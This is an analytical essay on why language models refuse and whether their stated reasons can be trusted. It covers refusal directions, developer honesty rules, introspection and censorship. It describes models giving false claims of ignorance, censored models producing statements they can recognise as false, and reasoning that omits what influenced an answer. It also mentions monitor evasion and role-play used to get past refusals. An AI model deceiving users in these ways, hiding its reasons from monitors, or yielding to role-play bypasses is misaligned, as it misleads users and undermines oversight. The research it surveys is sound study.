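Safety refusals in the same model had a different trigger. Claude declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, although it would write one for either product alone. Across 200 harmful prompts, features for particular dangers fed into more general "harmful request" features, which led to refusal. The model seems to learn about the dangers in pre-training and to learn to refuse in response to them in fine-tuning. So it abstains by default unless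 it recognises the subject, but it refuses on safety grounds only when something in the request triggers it. Both processes could still lead to the same final mechanism.

### Four matched questions

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Yuri Son and three colleagues, compares the two kinds of "no" using questions written in sets of four. The questions in each set share a topic and have nearly the same wording. Two should get a "no", and the other two are controls that should get an answer. Son and colleagues matched the questions this way because comparing trivia questions with requests for malware would mostly pick up the difference between trivia and malware.

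| | Question that should get a "no" | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The phone number of Zane Carter, a character from *The Lost City* | The same request about something real and well known |
| Safety | The phone number of a resident in the user's apartment building | The same request about a harmless target |

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 candidate pairs of knowledge and safety questions, and automatic checks reduced them to 269 complete sets of four. Son and colleagues then put every question to six models. Three were chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The others were the same three after extra training, first in declining what they didn't know and then in declining harmful requests. The researchers kept only the 213 sets in which all six models declined the two questions they should decline and answered both controls.

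For each set, they subtracted the activation on each control from the activation on the matching declined question, then averaged the differences. This gave a knowledge direction and a safety direction at every layer. The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.699 to 0.794, depending on the model, a quarter to halfway through the layers. At that peak, the directions were about 37 to 46 degrees apart, far closer than chance would produce.

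Son and colleagues also calculated how much of each direction the two have in common. Let *k* and *s* be the knowledge and safety directions, both scaled to length 1, and let *c* be their cosine. The common line runs halfway between them, along *k* + *s*, which has length √(2 + 2*c*). Each direction then splits into two parts:

part along the common line = (1 + *c*)/√(2 + 2*c*) = √((1 + *c*)/2)

part at right angles to it = √((1 − *c*)/2)

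With *c* = 0.794, these come to √0.897 = 0.947 and √0.103 = 0.321. With *c* = 0.699, they are 0.922 and 0.388. The squares of the two parts add up to 1, so the common part accounts for about 85–90% of the squared length.

The 0.947 figure makes the overlap look larger than it is, because even two unrelated directions (*c* = 0) would each have √0.5 ≈ 0.707 of their length along the line halfway between them. The cosine would be zero in that case, so it is a better summary.

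### What probes could and couldn't tell apart

The two kinds of "no" may not be interchangeable even when the cosine between them is high. Son and colleagues trained one probe to separate knowledge questions from their controls and another to separate safety questions from theirs. They then tested each probe on the other kind of question, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the six models |
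|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Knowledge questions | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety questions | Safety questions | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety questions | Knowledge questions | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge questions | Safety questions | 0.58–0.63 |

A probe trained on safety refusals worked about as well on abstentions, but one trained on abstentions did little better than guessing on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on features common to both, while abstention depends more on features of its own. Lindsey and colleagues' findings suggest that abstention's own features may include some that detect unfamiliar names. A probe could do very well on the knowledge questions by using these, but they would not help with a question about a neighbour. The threshold may also contribute to the poor result, because a probe with a useful direction can still score badly if the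 other questions need a different threshold.

Another probe was trained to distinguish the knowledge questions from the safety questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored only about 0.11 higher than a version trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained to distinguish declined questions of either kind from all the controls scored about 0.45 higher than its shuffled version. Even with full access to the activations, it was much easier to detect that the model would say "no" than to tell which kind of "no" it would be.

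### Committing first, giving grounds later

Son and colleagues explain their results as a "commit-then-specify" process. They propose that the model first commits to declining, through a mechanism that both kinds of "no" share. Later layers then determine whether the reason is a lack of knowledge or a rule.

Their main evidence for the order comes from the final layers. They took the part of the last layer's knowledge direction that the safety direction doesn't share, and measured how far the activations moved along it at every earlier layer. The values for both kinds of question stayed near zero through most of the model, then separated sharply at the end. When the researchers translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "certainly". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions had words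 like "presently" on the knowledge side, and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

Some of this pattern follows from the method. Under the halfway-line calculation, the unshared parts of the two directions are exact opposites, so the two kinds of question had to end up on opposite sides in the last layer. The measurement also didn't scale the shift at each layer to a standard length, so larger shifts near the end would exaggerate the separation. Most of the divergence still came late when the analysis was repeated with other reference layers, which helps with the first problem but not the second.

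The model may also work out its grounds before the separation appears. The difference in how well the probes transferred was already present in early layers, so those layers hold some information that distinguishes the two kinds of question. The late layers may mostly turn that information into words. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports similar evidence for Gemma 2 9B. For one refusal component, the most prominent features at layer 9 concerned content, such as chemical reactions and step-by-step guides, while those at layer 31 concerned apologies and safety warnings.

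Behavioural tests gave the account some support. Son and colleagues added each direction to the models' activations during control questions, which the models would normally answer. Refusals generally increased, most in the retrained Llama model and least in the retrained Gemma model. Adding only the unshared part of a direction changed the reason the model gave. In the example they show, the model responded to the same question with a reply about missing information when they added the knowledge part, and with one about safety when they added the safety part. However, they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a direction that made the model apologise more would raise the count even if the reply went on to help.

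*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 11 kinds of non-answer, including responses to requests the model can't carry out, incomplete requests and harmful ones. Steering three models along nearly any of the 11 directions made them decline almost everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the kind of reply they produced. The one for requests that treat the model as human produced statements about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of features common to all 11 kinds, plus others specific to a subject or style. This is consistent with a shared commitment to declining that has separate grounds, though it doesn't show whether the commitment or the grounds come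 first.

### Why other studies find less overlap

Several studies have found much lower cosines than Son and colleagues did. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan concludes that refusal and abstention do not share a dominant direction. An intervention that cut safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B from 98% to 16% left abstention about the same (82% before, 88% after).

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* used pairs of questions that differed in only one or two phrases, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. The cosine between the abstention and safety directions was low, but steering along either one still affected the other behaviour. In one example, steering along the safety direction made the model invent an actress for a nonexistent film character, when it had previously expressed doubt. A low cosine therefore doesn't guarantee that two behaviours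 are independent.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked at questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the models often answered anyway, for example by giving the cotangent as 0. This direction had almost nothing in common with the safety direction.

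| Study | Models | What the model lacked | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Six, 7–9 billion parameters | A real or verifiable target, on mostly sensitive topics | 0.70–0.79 at the peak layer |
| *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | Qwen3-4B | Knowledge of invented people and works | 0.19 between the most effective layers |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Enough knowledge to answer | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
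| Du and Hu | 11, with 1.7–70 billion parameters | Any valid answer, in mathematics and code | 0.09 on average |

The results disagree even when the model is the same. For Gemma 2 9B, Aaliyan reports a cosine of 0.12 at the layer with the strongest safety signal, while Son and colleagues report a peak of 0.71. They chose their layers differently, but the difference in their questions probably matters more.

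Closely matching the two sets of questions may reveal an overlap that would be missed with unmatched questions. If the knowledge questions are trivia and the safety questions are requests for criminal instructions, the two directions will also reflect differences in subject and style, which could lower the cosine between them. Son and colleagues matched the questions carefully for this reason.

The matching may also have created some of the overlap. In their dataset, the knowledge questions cover the same 20 topics as the safety questions, including personal data, surveillance, forged documents and dangerous chemicals. The researchers also removed words such as "fictional" that would have revealed that a target did not exist. A model asked for an unfamiliar person's phone number might decline because it doesn't have the number, because phone numbers are private, or for both reasons. The final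 check tested only whether the models declined, not why, so some of the "knowledge refusals" may have been partly safety refusals. Du and Hu's results show that such effects can be large. When they included everything in the activations, their average cosine rose from 0.09 to 0.24, and most of the 0.24 came from features that answerable questions also share, such as topic and format.

Son and colleagues try to rule out shared wording as an explanation, but their check doesn't succeed. They argue that if wording alone made the declined questions look alike inside the model, the controls should look at least as alike. The controls looked more alike in all six models, as the wording explanation predicts. Subtracting the controls is a better safeguard because it removes much of the wording's effect. A stronger test would use sets of four questions whose knowledge half concerned harmless subjects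 such as novels or sport.

### How far the account reaches

The main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models. Son and colleagues repeated the central measurements on two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and found peak cosines of 0.78 and 0.72. A second dataset, built from XSTest, gave 0.76 for the Qwen model. These checks make it less likely that the result is specific to one model family or one set of questions. But XSTest is also built around requests that are or sound harmful, so the problem with sensitive topics remains.

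All the questions were single messages. In a long conversation, an earlier request may affect how the model treats a later one, and nobody has shown that the same directions would still distinguish the model's grounds for saying no.

The researchers kept only the questions on which all six models behaved as intended, which is a more serious limit for anyone trying to understand a puzzling reply. This gave them clean examples, but it excluded questions on which the models disagreed, as well as cases where a model guessed instead of abstaining or refused something harmless. These cases are the most likely to puzzle a user, and the study can't show whether they follow the same process.

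### What this means for someone who sees only text

A chat user sees only the model's text, which reveals only part of what its activations contain. If the shared direction produces words like "sorry", a user can tell from an apology that the model has declined, but not why. A mention of privacy or missing records is more informative, but it isn't proof. In the steering experiments, such phrases changed while the question stayed the same, so the reason a model gives can depend on something other than the question.

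Even with access to the activations, you can't always tell a refusal from a genuine limit. A strong safety signal doesn't show that the model has the answer, and neither does the refusal itself. If a classifier outside the model blocks the request first, the activations may contain no refusal.

Son and colleagues changed the target of a request and kept nearly everything else the same. Users can do this without special access to a model, though they can't take the same measurements.

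## Can the model say truthfully why it did not answer?

The simplest way to find out why a chatbot gave no answer is to ask it. Its explanation is useful only if the developer lets the model give the real reason and the model can identify it. In their published rules, developers mostly favour openness, with exceptions. It is much less certain that models can identify their own reasons.

### What developers ask of their models

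OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Both companies train their models towards these documents and acknowledge that the models don't always follow them.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that a model that cannot follow an instruction should "be explicit about this" and then do what it can of the rest. The opening of the December edition, as reposted on CSDN, contains the same rule. In one example, an app's developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the Sun is in miles. The model should reply that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. The *Model Spec* treats giving kilometres without comment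 as misleading and a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as unhelpful. The approved reply doesn't explain why the model can't answer in miles. The reason is the developer's rule, since any current chatbot can convert kilometres to miles.

In another approved reply, a recipe app's assistant turns down a request for sports news by saying that its expertise is in recipes and cooking advice. The underlying model may know plenty about sport, but a user could easily take this for a genuine limit. OpenAI asks models not to hint at instructions that the user may not know about, so the model has to give some other reason for not answering.

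When a model can't give a good answer, OpenAI prefers a refusal to a misleading omission, and an omission to an outright lie. It ranks only revealing confidential information below lying, so it sometimes wants a model to claim ignorance falsely. If a straight answer would disclose dangerous information or instructions explicitly marked as confidential, the model should "answer as if it did not know the information". In one example, a user hoping to confirm a guess about a chemical weapon describes a way of combining certain chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for it. A refusal would confirm the guess, so OpenAI wants the model to say it isn't aware of any. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, but a false denial of knowledge seems to be an ordinary lie.

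There is a sensible reason for the exception. If a model refuses only when a guess is right, each refusal confirms the guess, and a patient user can piece together the whole secret. A model could prevent this without lying by refusing all such guesses, right or wrong. OpenAI recommends this approach when a user asks whether confidential instructions contain a particular word. In chemistry, however, it would mean refusing many harmless questions about industrial processes, which the model can still answer if it lies instead. OpenAI expects these situations to be extremely rare in normal use.

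Developers can also override the rule against lying. In another example, a developer tells a bot named Fred to say it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure". The company warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, but it still expects the model to follow the instruction.

Anthropic's constitution gives Claude less room to mislead. Claude may decline to reveal a system prompt or which model a product uses, but it should not deny being Claude. It should tell users what it can't help with, though it doesn't always have to explain why. The constitution also forbids delivering a "lower-quality or watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise", which it treats as a form of dishonesty. This rule applies to Claude's own choices, and Anthropic still built hidden degradation into Fable 5.

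| Situation | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't do all of a task | Be explicit about the part it leaves out | Decline openly, with or without a reason |
| The model gives a deliberately weaker answer | Covered by the general rule against misleading by omission | Specifically forbidden if the model hides it |
| A user asks about confidential instructions | Refuse; lie only as a last resort | May decline, but should not lie |
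| A user asks which model the product uses | A developer can have the model claim not to know | May decline, but should not deny being Claude |

Under either set of rules, a model can behave as intended and still leave the user without the reason.

### The reasons models give

When models refuse something plainly harmful, they usually give a reason. In the test by Li and colleagues, that reason was mostly ethical, and only 1% of non-compliant replies claimed inability. But models varied greatly: Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. The study's 16 models seem to be 12 models, four of which the researchers ran both with and without intermediate reasoning.

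The 1% figure depends on how you read "can't". Li and colleagues counted "I can't help with that" as giving no reason, and told their coders to disregard phrases such as "As an AI". A reply counted as a claim of inability only if it named something the model lacked, such as a tool, information or emotions. This is sensible, because people also say "I can't" when they turn down an invitation they could accept. Counting every unexplained refusal as a claim of inability would raise the figure from 1% to 24%.

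An ethical reason may be true, but it may justify a refusal without explaining what caused it. If a developer trained a model to refuse a request because the request is harmful, a full explanation includes both the harm and the training. OpenAI seems to want its models to mention the rule, at least in some cases. When a user asks why the model won't write erotica, OpenAI approves of the model answering that company policies prohibit it, and rejects a reply in which the model defends the restriction without mentioning the policy.

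People easily agree on which reason a reply states, but their agreement doesn't show that the reason is true. Two of the researchers independently labelled 77 refusals and chose the same one of the four types every time. Von Recum and colleagues' annotators agreed far less often, partly because they had 16 categories and had to infer a reason when the reply didn't give one.

Details unrelated to the request can also change the explanation. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no explanation fell from 18% to 9%, and the share that gave ethical reasons rose from 75% to 83%. This may be partly because it refused a slightly different set of requests. Refusal wording also changes over time. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in no more than 4% by early 2026, so users of recent commercial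 models can't expect a refusal to include an apology.

All 200 prompts were harmful, and none tested a genuine limit. Even a model that lacked the knowledge to comply would probably have cited ethics. The study therefore can't show how often claims of inability are true, or how well models explain that they are missing a fact or a tool.

### Predicting a refusal

A model that knows its own rules should be able to predict when it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this in four models, using 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with three wordings of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction, and an automatic classifier judged whether it refused.

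The table shows how often the predictions were right, first for all requests and then grouped by how the model actually behaved across the different wordings.

| Model | All requests | Consistently answered | Usually answered | Usually refused | Consistently refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
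| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

On the borderline requests, in the two "usually" columns, accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 78.8%. A model normally refused a borderline request in one or two of its three wordings, so always predicting the more common outcome for that request would be right two times in three, without distinguishing between the wordings. GPT-5.2 did about as well as that, and Llama did worse on the requests it usually answered. The Claude models did better, but each had only 32 to 38 borderline requests, so some of their advantage may be luck.

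With three wordings of each request, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Gondil also found almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely undecided, but this gap would appear however undecided they were.

To separate real discrimination from a general tendency to predict refusals, Gondil uses a measure from the psychology of perception:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

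The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model that couldn't tell which requests it would refuse would score 0, and one with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% would score about 3.3. The four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5 overall, but only 0.5 to 2.1 on borderline requests.

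Two of the models often predicted that they would refuse requests they then answered. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and an answer only 3 times. Llama wrongly predicted a refusal for 31% of the requests it consistently answered. Both models' predictions of a refusal were therefore less reliable than their predictions of an answer. GPT-5.2's mistakes were more evenly divided between the two kinds, but it gave 80% of them its highest confidence rating. Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings were more reliable, as 98.3% of the predictions it rated highest were right.

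In these results, a partial refusal counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. Claude and GPT often decline one part of a request and help with another, so a yes-or-no prediction doesn't describe their behaviour well.

A model can also predict a refusal without knowing its cause. Someone who uses chatbots regularly could predict many of these refusals from experience, and a language model might do the same because it has processed a great deal of text about chatbots. Gondil did not test whether a person or another model could make the predictions equally well, so the study can't separate self-knowledge from general knowledge. A model could also correctly predict that it will not provide a certain phone number, yet be wrong about whether that is because of privacy or because it doesn't have the number.

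### Can a model observe its own reasons?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, a comparison that Gondil's study lacks. They trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, then trained other models to make the same predictions from records of the first models' behaviour. The first models' predictions were generally more accurate, which suggests that they drew on something beyond those records. This advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

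Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked open models questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The results may differ because the tasks differed, or because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves.

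In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect their own internal states. He added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word at the start of the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model's explanation therefore depended partly on its internal state, but it could still be wrong about why the word was there.

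Models can also describe a method they didn't use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 through parallel processes, one estimating the total and another finding the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from text written by people, where it is common.

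A model could explain a refusal in the same way, by giving the reason that usually accompanies such a refusal. The steering experiments by Son and colleagues fit this account, since they changed the stated reason without changing the question. When a safety classifier blocked the request, the model has even less information and can only guess at the reason unless the software passes on the classifier's decision.

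### Does written reasoning help?

Intermediate reasoning, which a model writes before its answer, can omit something that influenced the answer, just as an explanation given afterwards can. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a note that a professor thought it was correct. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

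These were early reasoning models, and a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models have more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written reasoning. If this extends to refusals, the written reasoning should be most informative about difficult borderline requests. Refusing an obviously dangerous request takes little work, so the written reasoning may leave out whatever triggered the refusal.

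Deliberative alignment complicates this further because it trains the model to refer to a safety policy in its reasoning. When the model does so, the policy may have decided its response, as the training intended, or the reference may be a habit of wording. Most users can't read the full reasoning. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users and developers, except possibly in summary, partly because it may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules and partly for competitive reasons.

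### When a claim of ignorance is false

Some models withhold information because of political censorship. Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and developers in China restrict what their models say about subjects such as the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. These restrictions can produce a refusal, an evasion or a false statement, which mislead users to different degrees.

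OpenAI's Model Spec gives examples of the first two, as replies its models should not give to a question about Tiananmen Square. One reply says the question is "beyond my current scope", which makes a rule sound like a limit but at least shows the user that something is missing. The other describes the square as a site of cultural and historical significance and never mentions the massacre. A user who had not heard of the massacre would think that answer was complete.

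Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

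A false answer like that could come from a genuine limit. If censors had removed most mentions of Liu from the training text, the model might be guessing. Pan and Xu found that the country a model came from made more difference than whether they asked in Chinese or English. This makes censored Chinese-language text a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but it doesn't show what caused any one error.

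*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model can have enough information to recognise a false statement and still produce it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often made false statements about Tiananmen or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, but occasionally answered correctly, so they must have stored at least some of the facts. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether their own replies were true, the models did almost as well as one without the censorship.

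In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. The reasoning often contained sensitive material that the answer left out or reworded. In those cases, the reasoning was more informative than the answer, though Chen and colleagues' results suggest it could still be incomplete.

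Models from other countries also withhold political information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models with questions about political figures and found refusals or omissions in all three groups. More generally, developers can deliberately make a model perform below its ability.

If a developer has trained a model to say falsely that it doesn't know something, that answer is a refusal, unlike when the model mistakenly says it can't do something and nobody intended it to. The user may read the same sentence in both cases, and asking the model to confirm it may only produce that sentence again.

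### Labelling refusals by category

If a model's explanation is unreliable, developers could train it to label each refusal instead. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this by adding a token to the start of every example reply during fine-tuning. The token marks the reply as either an ordinary answer or a category of refusal, such as unsafe requests or requests the model can't support. The trained model then produces one of these tokens before its reply.

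The model gives each category's token a probability, *p*, and the developer sets a threshold, *t*. The model refuses on those grounds when

*p* > *t*

Raising *t* for one category makes those refusals rarer without retraining the model. Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to give developers this control, but an app could also show the category to the user. "Declined for safety reasons" and "Declined because information is missing" would both be more useful than "I can't help with that". Anthropic's software already reports categories for requests that its classifiers block, and refusal tokens could provide categories for the model's own refusals.

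The labels would be only as good as the examples used to train the model. Von Recum and colleagues' annotators often disagreed, so training data could easily contain wrong or inconsistent labels. The model may also be better at signalling that it is declining than at identifying why, as the probes in Son and colleagues' study were.

A refusal token is also a trained output, like the sentence that follows it. A developer that wanted to hide a rule could train the model to use a "missing information" token for forbidden subjects, and a non-answer caused by an outside classifier might have no token. But someone can test whether a token's category is accurate. If the model uses the "missing information" token, supplying the information should lead to an answer.

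## Does role-play show what the model would otherwise say?

Asking a chatbot to play a character, such as a pirate or an escaped robot, can bring out material that the usual assistant leaves out, but the role also adds material of its own. People who distrust a chatbot's account of itself sometimes try this, and some conclude that the character has revealed what the model really thinks. However, they can't tell from the reply alone which parts the role added.

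### The model as a player of characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the simplest way to turn a model that continues text into a chatbot. A developer puts a hidden script before the conversation that introduces a helpful assistant and gives a few lines of sample dialogue. When the user types a question, the model continues the script with what such an assistant would plausibly say. On this view, the assistant is a character the model writes, just as a pirate would be.

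Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improviser rather than to an actor who has studied one part in advance. Many characters are compatible with the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which the chatbot has to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. Suppose the user gives up, and the chatbot says it was thinking of a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time. The chatbot had not chosen one, though a model that writes hidden notes before it replies could record an object and keep to it.

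Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a model that has only been pre-trained. They leave open how well their account fits fine-tuned models, the kind people use.

### The assistant as a trained character

Later research has measured character traits inside fine-tuned models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model produces some replies that show the trait and some that don't, and researchers subtract the average activation for the second group from the average for the first, as they do to find the refusal direction. Adding the vector to the model's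 activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can monitor a model's character by measuring how far its activations extend along the vector. Fine-tuning can shift a model along these directions, sometimes in ways its developers didn't expect.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole characters. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, including one about people who take credit for others' work. The researchers discarded replies that didn't show the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They also recorded the models answering these questions as themselves.

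They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, only about 3% of the way in from the edge, while on the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined

assistant axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation in the other roles

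The axis seems to exist in models before fine-tuning. When the researchers extracted it from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding pre-trained models towards the assistant end, those models more often described their job as therapist or consultant, and less often as a religious calling. Fine-tuning apparently builds the assistant from helpful human characters the model can already write, then adds details such as being an AI.

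A model isn't held very firmly in the assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three models stayed close to that character when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted away when the user talked about emotional troubles or asked about the nature of AI. How close a model stayed depended mostly on the user's latest message. Current products may stay in character better, since none of the three is a leading commercial model, none used intermediate reasoning, and other language models played the users.

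### The argument for a hidden self

The popular argument has three premises, although people rarely state the third.

1. Safety training suppresses some of what a model would say.
2. Playing a role lifts the suppression.
3. Underneath is a settled view that belongs to the model.

If all three are true, the character says what the model really thinks.

The first premise is correct, but safety training suppresses many replies at once. When asked about the monarchy, a model that has only been pre-trained might answer as a royalist, a republican or a bored teenager. If safety training makes all three less likely, undoing that change in probabilities would bring back the mixture rather than reveal a single hidden reply.

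Role-play can remove some of a model's restraints, but the role also shapes the answers. People have used role-play to get past refusals, and developers train their models against it. Lu and colleagues also found that the further a role moved a model from the assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. If roles only removed restraints, the two should have behaved alike, so some of what the demon said came from the word "demon".

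The evidence counts most against the third premise. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Normally it said a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo, and when they steered it further, it talked like a mystic. Only the first answer is true, and it came from the assistant persona. When steered away from that persona, Qwen usually claimed a human life, Gemma mostly invented nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally, so it would be strange to call any of these a model's real self.

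Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked the 1-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2 for a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 attempts it described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. It could write as a machine, and did so in 12 of 25 attempts when asked for the diary of a fictional AI. The human diaries can't be read as confessions, because the model doesn't go for walks or hear birds.

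### Tendencies that training can hide

Defenders of the argument still have a point if they give up the idea of a self, because training can conceal a stable tendency that a change of role can expose. The censored Qwen3 models, for example, contained more information about Tiananmen than their usual answers suggested. Šekrst also summarises a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that safety training made models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, to animals and to natural objects. Intervening on the models' internal direction for refusal changed this inclination. Because the pattern extends to animals and natural objects, it is too broad to be the product of a single role.

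A single role can't establish that a model leans a particular way. Suppose a chatbot declines to say which of two political parties it prefers, but chooses the first when playing a pirate. It may be imitating how pirates talk in its training text. If it also chooses the first party when playing a nurse, a chess coach and a retired judge, and continues to do so when the user rewords the question, the model probably does lean that way in what it writes. The assistant's neutrality had hidden this tendency, which could matter to people who use the model to summarise the news. Whether a tendency to write certain sentences counts as an opinion depends on what else an opinion requires, and more role-play won't settle that.

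Role-play is useful for finding things to investigate. But a surprising line is more likely to come from the role than a line that every character repeats, so the popular argument is wrong to treat the most surprising character as the most honest one.

### What a character's answer can show

Suppose the assistant says it can't write Latin, but then, playing a Roman senator, writes a correct Latin sentence that the user had not supplied. This shows that the model can write Latin, and anyone who knows the language can check the sentence. If the senator also says he longs for the Republic, this shows only that the model can write a character who says so. The same is true of a robot character that says it longs for freedom, even though that line seems to be about the model itself.

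| What the character produces | What it shows | What could confirm more |
|---|---|---|
| A correct Latin sentence | The model can write Latin | More sentences, checked by someone who reads Latin |
| A denial of knowing something | The model can write an ignorant character | The same question outside the role |
| A political opinion | The model can write that opinion | The same preference in many roles and wordings |
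| A list of its secret instructions | The model can write plausible instructions | The real instructions, from the company that runs the product |
| A fear of being switched off | The model can write that fear | No agreed test exists |

Even the first row needs care. A character's wrong answer proves little about the model's ability, since the model may be playing someone who would get it wrong. An unchecked confident answer is also weak evidence, because a role can make the model less likely to admit that it doesn't know, as well as less likely to refuse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "pickleball" without the chat format, it was guessing, not revealing an answer that the assistant had withheld.

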